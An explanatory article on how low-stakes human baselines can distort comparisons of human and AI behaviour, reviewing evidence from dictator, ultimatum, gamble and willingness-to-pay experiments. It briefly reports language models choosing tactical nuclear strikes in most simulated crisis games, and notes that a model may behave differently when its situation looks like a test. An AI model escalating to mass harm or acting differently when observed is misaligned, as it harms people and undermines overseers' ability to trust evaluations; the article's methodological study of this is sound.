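# Low-Stakes Human Baselines in Comparisons of Human and AI Behaviour

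## What a human baseline is and how low stakes can mislead

A human baseline is data on how people behave in a task, which researchers compare with an AI model's behaviour. Many claims about the character of AI models, including how aggressive or generous they are, rest on one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne recorded tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of the games and concluded that the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which human leaders have kept since 1945, barely restrained the models. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-4 how it would divide $100 with another player. It chose an even split, while people in the same game gave away about $26 on average.

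The people in the two comparisons faced very different stakes. Payne's games had no human players, and the human baseline is the historical record, in which leaders risked their countries. The people in the generosity comparison had little or nothing at stake. They were mostly college and high-school students on a classroom platform, where most choices earned no money. The models had nothing to lose in either study, so neither comparison shows directly how a model would differ from a person if the consequences were real for both.

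The stakes of a choice are what the decision-maker or someone else actually gains or loses by it. Stated stakes are the gains and losses described in the instructions or prompt, whether or not they occur. For example, a prompt that tells a model to divide $100 has stated stakes of $100 and actual stakes of zero. A choice is hypothetical if the person knows that nobody will pay or carry out the outcome. In an incentivised choice, the experimenters do pay or carry out the outcome, at least with some known probability. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people choose hypothetically and what they choose for real.

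External validity is the extent to which behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the setting the researchers want to learn about. Researchers have long worried about it in experiments on people. When a study compares people with a model, the worry applies to both, because either may act differently outside the study.

Published baselines often lack the details readers need to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Only 49 give a human baseline, and of those, one states the participants' time limit and one states their screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, calls for reports to include the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Stakes should count as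 one of those differences. They matter more in tests of generosity or aggression, where they are part of what the person is deciding about, than in tests of skill, where weak incentives mainly reduce effort.

### The dictator and ultimatum games

Much of the evidence on stakes comes from two games about dividing money. In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, one person, the proposer, suggests a division, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

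Many people give up money in dictator and ultimatum games. Someone who cared only about money would keep everything as dictator and accept any positive amount as responder, and a proposer who foresaw that acceptance would offer the smallest amount possible. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites the usual reference figures, which come from two meta-analyses (statistical syntheses of many experiments). In Engel's (2011), 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' (2004), proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of positive offers. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) found a similar average gift by dictators, 27.5%, in a later collection of experiments.

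The conference version of *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis that Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021) later published, excluded every experiment with no money or fake money, and every one in which the person dividing had less than $4. The researchers saw no reason to believe that people in a dictator game would decide the same way if the earnings were hypothetical. In the remaining experiments, dictators gave away 25.3% of the money on average, and the mean offer in ultimatum games was 41.5%. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others, raised the estimates to 30.6% and 42.6%.

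Ultimatum offers exceed dictator gifts because the responder can punish a low offer by rejecting it. Part of a 40% offer is therefore meant to avoid rejection, and researchers who want to measure generosity alone do better with the dictator game. Offers from language models have the same ambiguity. *How does AI Distribute the pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports a group of strikingly generous ultimatum offers from language models, and the reasoning behind those offers concerned the risk of rejection.

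Gifts varied widely around these averages. Mean gifts in the paid dictator experiments run from 6.3% to 47%, and a regression predicts gifts of about 36% in the least economically developed country in the sample and 21% in the most developed. The 26% from the classroom players falls well inside that range. The stakes were also real but small, with a median of about $10 in the dictator games. The 28% figure is therefore a fair summary of what people do with ten real dollars, but it may be a poor guide to what they do with a month's wages.

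### The error in a comparison

Let H_L be how people behave at low stakes and H_R how they behave at real stakes. Let A_T be how the model behaves in the test and A_D how it behaves in use, after deployment. All four are on one scale, such as the percentage of a sum that the player gives away. A typical study observes the gap A_T − H_L. The gap of interest is usually A_D − H_R. Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

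error = (A_T − H_L) − (A_D − H_R) = (A_T − A_D) − (H_L − H_R)

The first bracket on the right is the model's shift between use and test. The second is the corresponding shift in people, which equals hypothetical bias when the low-stakes choice is hypothetical. The study places the model too low relative to people if the error is negative, and too high if it is positive. The error is zero if neither side shifts or if both shift by the same amount in the same direction, so a study with poor external validity on both sides can still measure the gap correctly.

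In an invented example, people give away 40% of a sum when the choice is hypothetical and 28% when the money is real, while a model gives 50% in both settings. The observed gap is 50 − 40 = 10 points, but the gap of interest, with real money, is 50 − 28 = 22 points. The error is the model's difference between settings minus the human difference, (50 − 50) − (40 − 28) = −12, so the study understates the gap by 12 points.

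The people in this study had nothing at stake, but that is not a reason to discount its finding, since better human data would make the model look more generous by comparison. The table shows that other models would compare differently with the same people.

| Model in the test (A_T) | Model in use (A_D) | Observed gap (A_T − H_L) | Gap of interest (A_D − H_R) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +10 | +22 | −12 |
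| 40% | 40% | 0 | +12 | −12 |
| 34% | 34% | −6 | +6 | −12 |
| 28% | 28% | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| 50% | 38% | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | +10 | −8 | +18 |

A model that gives 40% matches the people in the study, but it gives 12 points more than they do when the money is real, so the weak baseline hides a difference. A model that gives 28% looks stingy beside people giving away imaginary money, although it gives the same share as they do with real money, so the weak baseline creates a false difference. A model that gives 34% looks less generous than people, although it gives more than they do with real money, so the measured difference has the wrong sign.

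In the last two rows, the model's behaviour shifts as well. A_D is often the hardest of the four quantities to measure. Researchers can raise the stated stakes in a prompt, but they cannot easily make the model gain or lose anything, and a model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test. A study that improves only its human data removes one source of error and leaves the other. In the fifth row, the two shifts cancel, so replacing the hypothetical human data with real choices would turn a correct gap of 10 points into an incorrect gap of 22.

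The direction in which stakes shift human behaviour is also an empirical question. The example probably has the direction right for generosity. Flage's meta-analysis covers games in which the dictator starts with nothing and may take from the other person's money, and people take less in those games when the payoffs are hypothetical, since being considerate then costs them no money. The pattern may differ elsewhere. If people are more reckless in a simulated war than in a real one, the low-stakes baseline will be too warlike, and a model that matches it will look normal even though it is more aggressive than real leaders.

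### Models in a game, people in history

Payne's study does not observe A_T − H_L, because no people played the game. It sets the model in a test against people in the world, which makes it a mixed comparison, A_T − H_R. That gap has two parts:

A_T − H_R = (A_T − H_L) + (H_L − H_R)

The contrast between models in a game and people in history combines two differences, one between models and people in the same game, and one between people in the game and people in the real situation. Without human players, we can't tell how much each difference contributes. If people in the same simulation also used nuclear weapons in most games, nearly all of the contrast would come from the game, and very little from any difference between models and people.

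Payne points out that the historical record also has a weakness. It covers only about 80 years, with no nuclear use in a crisis between great powers, and it may make the taboo look stronger than it is because the crisis that would break it has not happened. In this case, H_R is an estimate from a few events that never repeat under controlled conditions.

But if the historical data were good and came from comparable situations, the error in a mixed comparison would be (A_T − H_R) − (A_D − H_R) = A_T − A_D. This is the model's full shift, with no human shift to offset it.

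Mixed comparisons also occur within a single game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models the instructions from an ultimatum experiment in which villagers in Northeast India had played for real rupees. The models played for no money. Four were consistently more generous than the villagers, two were consistently less generous, and four were more generous at some sums and less generous at others. Using the same task for both sides is a large improvement on a comparison with history, but the stakes still differ.

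### Which baseline a question needs

Low-stakes data are sometimes the right baseline. A researcher may want to know whether a model acts like people in the same test, for instance to use it in place of human participants in surveys or hypothetical experiments. That comparison needs H_L, the data from people who saw the same instructions and the same stated stakes. Paying those people would spoil it. Mei and colleagues asked a question of this kind. They drew one choice at random from the model and one from the human data, and calculated which was more typical of people. Classroom data can answer that question, at least for the sort of people who were in the classrooms.

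Whether a model acts like people in the world is a different question. Answering it requires H_R and A_D, which a good answer to the first question does not supply. The two questions are easy to confuse. Mei and colleagues suggested, based on their games, that AI may be well suited to negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving. According to the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, by Wadley, the results "should increase people's trust in AI in certain tasks", including the same three. But people in a real dispute have something to lose, and human mediators have reputations and fees to protect. A game with fictitious payoffs does not measure how those mediators behave or how a model would behave in their place.

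Occasionally the mixed comparison is the right one. Payne proposes running thousands of simulated games with models to explore how crises between human leaders might unfold. In that use the simulation is the deployment, so A_D equals A_T, and A_T − H_R is the gap of interest. A model that launches nuclear weapons far more readily than real leaders would is a poor simulator of them, whatever the cause. The games do not measure whether the same model would give a real leader dangerous advice, because A_D would then be its behaviour in an actual crisis.

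## Paid and unpaid choices in economic experiments

Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether experiments should pay people for their choices. Researchers have run the same tasks with and without real money, and the differences in behaviour are estimates of the human shift, H_L − H_R. The shift is large for some kinds of choice and close to zero for others.

### Why economists pay and many psychologists do not

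Economists' case for paying participants comes from induced value theory, which Vernon Smith (1976) set out in *Experimental economics*. To test a theory of markets, a researcher has to know what the goods are worth to each buyer and seller, and normally only the buyers and sellers know that. Smith proposed using money to create the values. For example, an experimenter promises to pay a buyer $5 minus the price of a token, so a buyer who gets the token for $3 earns $2. The token has no other use, so the experimenter knows its value to the buyer, can work out what a profit-seeking buyer would do, and can check whether people do it.

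The method works only if people want more of the reward and the reward depends on their choices in a way they understand. Economists call the second condition salience. A fee for turning up is not salient, because people get it whatever they choose. The reward must also outweigh whatever else people care about during the experiment, such as avoiding boredom or the effort of thinking, which economists call dominance.

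Smith accepted that asking people to imagine making a profit is often enough in simple tasks, but expected imaginary values to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs". *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) traces this belief to Smith's laboratory auctions, in which prices settled sharply only when the traders earned real money.

A betting task shows how people can behave when the reward is too small to outweigh their other motives. Over many rounds, people bet on whether a red or a green light will come on, and red has a 60% chance each time. Always betting on red wins 60% of rounds on average, while betting on red 60% of the time wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. People typically bet on red between 60% and 100% of the time, and more often as the payment rises. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people find the task dull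 and give up a little money for variety, but stop doing so when they would lose too much.

Paying participants became close to compulsory in economics experiments. Camerer and Hogarth searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found no published experiment without payment for performance. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy (2026) reports that the journal *Experimental Economics* still considers only experiments with incentives, and he thinks the field has become too attached to the rule.

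Many psychologists expect volunteers to try hard without pay, and doubt that trying harder always helps. Payment can also worsen performance. Gneezy describes an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) in which people who earned a small sum for answering IQ questions did worse than people who earned nothing. In another experiment, by Ariely and colleagues (2009), very high pay lowered performance on some tasks that needed memory, creativity or motor skill.

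Hypothetical questions also let researchers ask about sums they could never afford to pay. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky relied on such questions in their influential 1979 work on risk, assuming that people often know how they would act in a real situation and have no special reason to disguise their preferences. Researchers can test that assumption by paying some people and not others, but for a long time few psychologists did. *Experimental practices in economics* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2001) reviewed 186 studies from a journal of decision research. By Gneezy's account, only ten of them systematically compared payment with no payment, and five of those found no significant main effect of payment on performance.

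### Trying harder and looking good

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied payment and found that the most common result was no change in average performance. Their review is easier to interpret if we separate tasks with a right answer from choices that depend on what a person wants.

Paying people can improve their performance on a task with a right answer by making them try harder, but only if more effort would help. One experiment in the review tested memory for 28 accounting checks. People who earned 10 cents for each correct item, with a bonus for the top scorers, recalled 12.0 on average, against 9.8 for people on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the checks on a list, the scores were nearly the same, at 16.3 and 15.8. In another experiment, people predicted which students had won honours, using a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid people mostly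 followed the formula and got 66% right, while paid people tried to beat it and got 63%.

Choices about giving, gambling or buying have no right answer. Without real payment, a person can appear generous or bold, or please the experimenter by promising to buy something, at no cost. Camerer and Hogarth found that people dividing money usually kept substantially more when the money was real. Among the experiments on gambling, three found no effect of payment, and nearly all the others found that people took fewer risks when they actually played the gambles. In a newer review, Gneezy calls the evidence on sharing mixed. Ben-Ner and colleagues (2008) found no statistically significant difference between real and hypothetical gifts in an experiment with $10 at stake.

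Camerer and Hogarth included many of the 74 studies simply because they knew of them, and they invited readers to treat the paper as an informed essay. Counting significant results can also hide small effects that appear across many studies. Their review is therefore a better guide to where payment matters than to how much it matters.

Payment also tends to narrow the spread of answers, even when the average does not change. In one experiment, committees of five chose a policy, and each member earned more the closer the result was to their preferred point. Raising the reward from a few cents per unit to between $1 and $3 barely changed the average outcome but sharply reduced the variation around it. This affects any test of whether an AI model's choice falls within the human range, such as Mei and colleagues' comparison. Careless or extreme answers from unpaid people widen that range, so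 a model can pass as human more easily.

### What people say they would pay

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something. Economists ask about it in surveys when a good has no market price, such as the protection of an endangered species, and companies ask about new products. The usual measure of hypothetical bias here is a ratio, often called the calibration factor:

calibration factor = hypothetical willingness to pay ÷ actual willingness to pay

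A factor of 1 means no bias. With a factor of 1.5, people who would really pay $10 say that they would pay $15.

What people say they would buy and what they do buy can differ widely, even for ordinary goods. Camerer and Hogarth cite an experiment by Cummings, Harrison and Rutström (1995) with juicers, chocolate and calculators, in which 31% of people said they would buy and 9% did.

*Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) compares six earlier meta-analyses of such studies. The evidence grew from 58 observations from 29 studies in List and Gallet (2001) to 908 observations from 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018).

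Even with more data, researchers have not agreed on what makes the bias larger. List and Gallet, Murphy and colleagues (2005) and Penn and Hu found less bias for private goods, which one buyer uses, than for public goods such as clean air. Little and Berrens (2004) found no significant difference, and Foster and Burrows (2017) found more bias for private goods. Murphy and colleagues and Little, Broadbent and Berrens (2012) found more bias among students, but neither Foster and Burrows nor Penn and Hu found a significant difference. Atozou and colleagues suspect that the statistical models are responsible for the conflicting results, because several observations often come from the same study and the earlier analyses did not fully account for what those observations have in common.

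Atozou and colleagues collected 462 observations from 87 studies and found a mean factor of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. The mean is higher because the factor cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. For example, if five studies find factors of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.9 and 10, the median is 1.4 but the mean is 3.1, and the last study accounts for nearly all of the difference. Very high factors arise easily when people actually pay almost nothing, because the factor is the stated amount divided by the amount paid. Averaging the factors also gives overstatement more weight than understatement. If one group states double what it would pay and another states half, their factors are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 although the errors are proportionally equal. Partly for this reason, researchers often analyse the logarithm of the factor, which gives those two errors equal weight.

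The median factor is a better guide to a typical study than the mean. If unpaid people say they would pay $21 for something, dividing by the median factor gives about $15, while using the mean gives about $10. Using the mean would overcorrect most baselines.

Both figures include surveys that used techniques to reduce the bias, such as warning people about it beforehand. In the 291 observations without such techniques, the mean was 2.52 and the median 1.58. Most comparisons of AI models with people don't use them either, so 1.58 is probably the fairer starting point for an unpaid human baseline of this kind.

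### Gambles with small and large sums

The best-known test of how stakes affect risk-taking is a list of ten choices in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Each choice is between a safer gamble, Option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, Option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both options have a 10% chance of their higher payoff. The chance rises by ten percentage points with each choice and reaches 100% in the last. People make all ten choices, and the experimenters then pick one at random and play it for money.

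The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff over many plays. At a 40% chance of the higher payoff, the expected values are:

Option A: 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76

Option B: 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60

At 50%, they are:

Option A: 0.5 × $2.00 + 0.5 × $1.60 = $1.80

Option B: 0.5 × $3.85 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $1.975

Option A is worth 16 cents more at 40%, and option B is worth about 18 cents more at 50%, so a risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected value, picks A in the first four choices and B in the other six. Anyone who picks A more than four times gives up some expected money for safety, so the number of safe choices measures risk aversion.

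Holt and Laury then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90. Most participants made the higher-scale choices twice, once with hypothetical payoffs and once with real ones. Participants were students and some business school faculty. Those in the 90-fold sessions earned about $225 on average. The table gives the average number of safe choices.

| Scale of the high payoffs | Low payoffs, real | High payoffs, hypothetical | High payoffs, real |
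|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Raising the hypothetical payoffs made almost no difference, but raising the real ones made people much more cautious. At 90 times the original scale, option A paid $180 or $144 and option B paid $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who faced these payoffs chose A until B was certain to pay $346.50. In the ninth choice, they turned down a gamble worth $312.75 on average for one worth $176.40.

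A common model of risk gives a payoff x the utility u(x) = x^(1−r) ÷ (1−r), where r measures risk aversion and is zero for a risk-neutral person. Multiplying all payoffs by k multiplies the utility of both options by k^(1−r), so under this model the preferred option stays the same at any scale. The real choices contradict the model but the hypothetical ones fit it, so relying on the hypothetical ones would also have misled a theorist. In the more flexible formula that Holt and Laury fitted to the real choices, r rises from about 0.3 for a payoff of $2, which they class as slightly risk averse, to about 1.2 for $180, which they class as highly risk averse.

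Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out that people in this design always faced the large real payoffs after the small ones, so the order of the tasks might have caused part of the change. In their data, people made 5.3 safe choices at the original scale and 6.4 when they went on to real payoffs ten times as large. People who saw only the larger payoffs made 6.0 safe choices, which suggests that larger payoffs do increase safe choices, but by less than when they follow smaller ones.

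Holt and Laury replied with new data from the University of Virginia, in which each person in the main comparison completed the list only once. A 20-fold increase in real payoffs raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while the same increase in hypothetical payoffs raised it from 5.6 to 5.7. The main finding therefore holds despite the objection, at least for increases of that size.

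At the original scale, paid and unpaid people in Virginia behaved almost identically, averaging 5.7 and 5.6 safe choices. Paying people a few dollars would therefore do little to correct a human baseline for a question about hundreds of dollars. Suppose a language model makes six safe choices when prompted with the 20-fold gambles. It is slightly more cautious than unpaid people, who average 5.7, but less cautious than people with real money at stake, who average 6.7.

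Very large incentives substantially changed how people handled risk, which Camerer and Hogarth had seen little reason to expect. Kahneman and Tversky's assumption also fails here, since people did not foresee how careful they would be. But nobody could lose their own savings in these gambles, so they are weak evidence about choices where a mistake can end a career or a life.

### Puzzles with a right answer

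Critics of psychology experiments often argue that people would stop making mistakes if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford to offer more than a month's income. Each student answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions of another kind with a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer.

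The questions came from four standard tests of reasoning:

- One test, of base-rate neglect, asks for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, when 1% of women have it, the scan detects 80% of cases and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so the answer is 8 ÷ 103, or about 8%. Most people answer far too high.
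- The Cognitive Reflection Test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
- In the Wason selection task, people decide which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule, such as "all cards with an even number are green on the other side".
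- An anchoring test gives people an irrelevant number and then asks for an estimate, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

People worked harder for the $130 bonus, taking about 40% longer to answer than people who could earn $1.30. The $1.30 bonus made no clear difference to response times. But the extra time did little to improve accuracy. The table gives the approximate share of correct answers, where "abstract" questions are put in bare terms and "intuitive" questions in more familiar ones.

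| Task | No bonus | $1.30 | $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card selection, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Card selection, intuitive | 53% | 59% | 62% |

The larger bonus produced a statistically significant gain over the smaller one only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the anchoring test, estimates moved by about half a point for every point of the irrelevant number, whatever the pay. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 to 18 percentage points from the larger bonus, depending on the task. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because the unpaid questions always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the later answers.

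Enke and colleagues think that people mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder does not easily give them one. An extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. The bat-and-ball question was an exception, which fits this explanation because it mainly requires people to distrust their first answer and check it.

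Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and economics students to forecast the results, and on average they predicted a 25% improvement from each increase in pay, much more than the experiment found. A critic who dismisses a human baseline in reasoning because nobody paid the participants may also be overestimating the effect of pay. If a model beats unpaid people by 40 points on puzzles like these, it would probably beat well-paid people too. The criticism is stronger when the task is tedious or depends on memory, because even small payments can raise scores on such tasks.

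### Waiting for a larger reward

Experiments on patience ask people to choose repeatedly between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Real payment can make these choices harder to interpret. Collecting money next month may take more trouble than collecting it today, so a person who takes the smaller sum may be avoiding that trouble rather than the wait. Hypothetical questions can leave out the extra trouble.

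*Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2022) compared paying every participant, paying one in ten and paying nobody. The 2,038 participants were in a laboratory in Spain, in the field in Nigeria or online in the UK. Their answers were mostly the same under all three schemes. The data ruled out a change of more than 0.18 standard deviations in any of four measures of patience. A change of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

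Brañas-Garza and colleagues' 2021 working paper concluded that hypothetical rewards were a good substitute for real ones, but that a lottery paying one person in ten was not. The published version, which reports the full sample, found the lottery acceptable too. Both versions supported using hypothetical rewards, so unpaid people are a reasonable baseline for an AI model's patience, at least with sums like those in the experiments. The three methods differ in who gets paid rather than in how much, so comparing them doesn't show whether paid and unpaid answers would differ with much larger sums, as they did for risk.

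### The shift by kind of choice

Each row of the table gives the change from an unpaid to a paid choice, except where the row compares two levels of pay. The changes are measured on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared across rows.

| Kind of choice | Direction when the stakes become real or larger | Rough size | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | People pay less than they say | Stated amounts are typically 1.4 times real ones, or 1.6 times without a corrective technique | Atozou and colleagues |
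| Gambles for a few dollars | No clear change | 5.6 safe choices out of ten unpaid, 5.7 paid | Holt and Laury |
| Gambles for tens or hundreds of dollars | More cautious | About one more safe choice out of ten at 20 times the original payoffs, and about two at 90 times | Holt and Laury |
| Reasoning puzzles | Slightly more accurate, or no change | About 10 percentage points on the Cognitive Reflection Test when pay rises 100-fold, and no clear gain elsewhere | Enke and colleagues |
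| Recall | More accurate | 12.0 items instead of 9.8 in one experiment | Camerer and Hogarth |
| Patience | No clear change | Less than 0.18 standard deviations | Brañas-Garza and colleagues |
| Sharing money | Less generous, or no change | Varies between experiments | Gneezy |

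## How larger sums change sharing and bargaining

The usual averages for dictator gifts and ultimatum offers come mainly from experiments with small sums, while real donations and disputes can involve far more money. A larger sum makes it more expensive to be fair and to punish someone who isn't.

### What theory predicts

Splitting $10 equally costs a dictator $5, while splitting $1,000 equally costs $500. If people want less fairness as its price rises, as they do with most goods, dictators should give away a smaller share of a larger sum. Rejecting an offer of 10% costs a responder $1 when the sum is $10 but $100 when it is $1,000, so responders should reject low percentage offers less often as the sum grows.

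In 1988, the economist Richard Thaler considered ultimatum games for $1,000 and $100,000 and predicted that the smallest offer people would accept would grow more slowly than the sum. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, review this prediction and several formal models that lead to similar ones. In a model by Matthew Rabin (1993), for example, the satisfaction people get from rewarding kindness or punishing unkindness has an upper limit, but the value of money does not, so a large enough sum outweighs that satisfaction.

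Ultimatum offers are harder to predict because a larger sum may lead proposers to offer a smaller share, if they expect less resistance, or a larger one, if they worry about having more to lose. Suppose responders accept every equal split but reject half of all 20% offers. Offering 20% then earns the proposer 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the sum on average, less than the 50% from an equal split. If a larger sum reduces the rejection rate to 10%, the low offer earns 0.9 × 80% = 72% on average. But with $1,000 to divide, a proposer who makes that offer gives up a certain $500 and accepts a 10% chance of getting nothing, and Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as real payoffs grew.

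### Gifts and offers in paid experiments

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combines 31 comparisons of smaller and larger sums, from 21 papers with 3,233 participants. It includes only experiments with real money. It excludes data from people who had earned the money they were dividing and from games in which the responder did not know the total, because both can lower offers.

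The effects were small. Dictators gave a smaller share of larger sums, by 0.145 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). If individual gifts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this would reduce an average gift of 28% to about 25%. The share offered in ultimatum games fell by 0.017 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.135 to a rise of 0.10. The difference between the two games could easily be due to chance.

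Most of the sums were modest. The median for the larger sum was $20 in dictator games and $100 in ultimatum games. Larney and colleagues therefore checked whether the effect grew with the ratio between the largest and smallest sums in a study. It hardly did in ultimatum games. For dictator games, they fitted this line:

effect = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(largest sum ÷ smallest sum)

The logarithm of 100 is 2, so a hundredfold increase gives an effect of −0.048 + 0.243 × 2 = 0.44 standard deviations. In the example with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gift would fall by about 9 points.

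The line is least reliable for very large sums. The only dictator experiment with a hundredfold difference, by Leibbrandt and colleagues (2015) in Bangladesh, compared about one day's wages with 100 days' wages. It had two versions, with 45 people in each. With the larger sum, the share that dictators left to the other person fell by 1.10 standard deviations in the version where they gave money away. The share rose by 0.10 in the version where they took money from the other person, a change well within the range of chance.

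Larney and colleagues note that the effect of the sum should not be a problem for most experiments, which compare two groups of people playing for the same sum. Any effect is then the same in both groups. But a comparison between people and an AI model depends on how much people actually give, so even a modest effect of the sum can change the result.

### Rejecting part of a year's income

Larney and colleagues studied only the people making offers. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues (2011) tested whether responders would still reject unfair offers when doing so cost them a large part of their income. They ran the experiment in eight villages in northeast India, where low wages let them offer stakes that were very large relative to income. The 916 participants formed 458 pairs, and each person played once.

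Each pair divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). The smallest sum was worth about 1.6 hours of local wages and the largest about 1,600 hours, roughly a year's income. A 10% offer was therefore worth about ten minutes' work at the lowest stakes and a month's work at the highest.

Very low offers are rare in ordinary ultimatum games, so it is hard to study how people respond to them. Andersen and colleagues therefore encouraged low offers. According to Polachek and colleagues, the instructions told proposers that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount, and that a proposer facing such a responder should offer the minimum. Offers averaged 19% of the sum, about half the usual figure, and 88% of them were below 30%. When the sums were larger, proposers offered a smaller share but more rupees.

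Responders became much less likely to reject offers as the sums grew. The table gives rejection rates for villagers who had not earned money in an earlier task, and for offers of less than half in Slonim and Roth's (1998) experiment in Slovakia. Both sets of figures come from Karagözoğlu and Urhan's survey.

| Experiment | Sum in hours of local wages | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.6 | 46% |
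| India | 16 | 36% |
| India | 160 | 20% |
| India | 1,600 | 0% |
| Slovakia | 2.5 | 26% |
| Slovakia | 12.5 | 16% |
| Slovakia | 62.5 | 14% |

The Indian rejection rates are probably higher at similar stakes because the offers were so low. Within India, rejections fell as the sums grew, even though proposers offered a smaller share, which would normally lead to more rejections. The larger sums themselves must have made responders more willing to accept.

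The zero in the table comes from very few people. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the study, responders rejected one of the 24 offers at the highest stakes. Even if the true rejection rate were 15%, there would be one or no rejections in 24 offers about one time in ten. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rejections become much rarer, but not that they disappear. When the sum was worth a month's income, responders still rejected more than a quarter of offers.

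### Hypothetical sums up to $10,000

Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, tested a wider range of sums, from 20 to 200,000 Czech crowns (about $1 to $10,000), but the sums were hypothetical. The largest was about two-thirds of the average annual Czech wage. The participants, 524 biology students in Prague, filled in a questionnaire after a written test. Some answered for all five sums and others for only one.

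| Sum | Average dictator gift | Average ultimatum offer | Average smallest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 28.3% | 45.8% | 41.9% |
| $10 | 27.9% | 43.4% | 37.9% |
| $100 | 24.7% | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| $1,000 | 23.6% | 38.7% | 33.4% |
| $10,000 | 23.3% | 37.2% | 30.1% |

All three shares fell as the sum rose, so the students did respond to the size of the imaginary sum. But their answers about which offers they would reject are hard to believe for the largest sum. On average, they said they would refuse anything below about 30% of $10,000, including offers worth more than two months' average pay. The Indian villagers played for real money and mostly received offers below 30%, yet almost all of them accepted when the sum was largest.

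The two studies differ in much more than payment, but an experiment in Indonesia by Cameron (1999) had a similar result. Responders in its large-stakes game were less willing to accept low offers when the money was hypothetical than when it was real.

Novakova and Flegr argue that the lack of payment probably made little difference. One of their reasons is that similar students in another experiment gave away 31.9% of 10 real crowns, close to the 28.3% of 20 hypothetical crowns that their own participants gave. But 10 crowns is only about 50 cents, so this agreement is weak evidence about choices involving $10,000. The gap between real and hypothetical choices may grow with the sum, as it did for gambles.

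### Cooperation for large prizes

Television producers can offer prizes that few researchers could afford. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examines the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which the last two contestants played for a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. Each secretly chose to split or steal. If both chose to split, each got half. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything. If both chose to steal, neither got anything.

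Stealing doubles a contestant's winnings if the other person splits, and makes no difference if the other person steals. Someone who cared only about money would have no reason to split, but contestants split slightly more than half the time.

Contestants were especially cooperative when the jackpot was small by the standards of the show, even if most people would think it a lot of money. Van den Assem and colleagues call this the "big peanuts" phenomenon. A few hundred pounds can look trivial to someone who has just seen much larger amounts, though the same person might treat it as a serious sum in a laboratory. How large the stakes seem therefore depends partly on what people compare them with.

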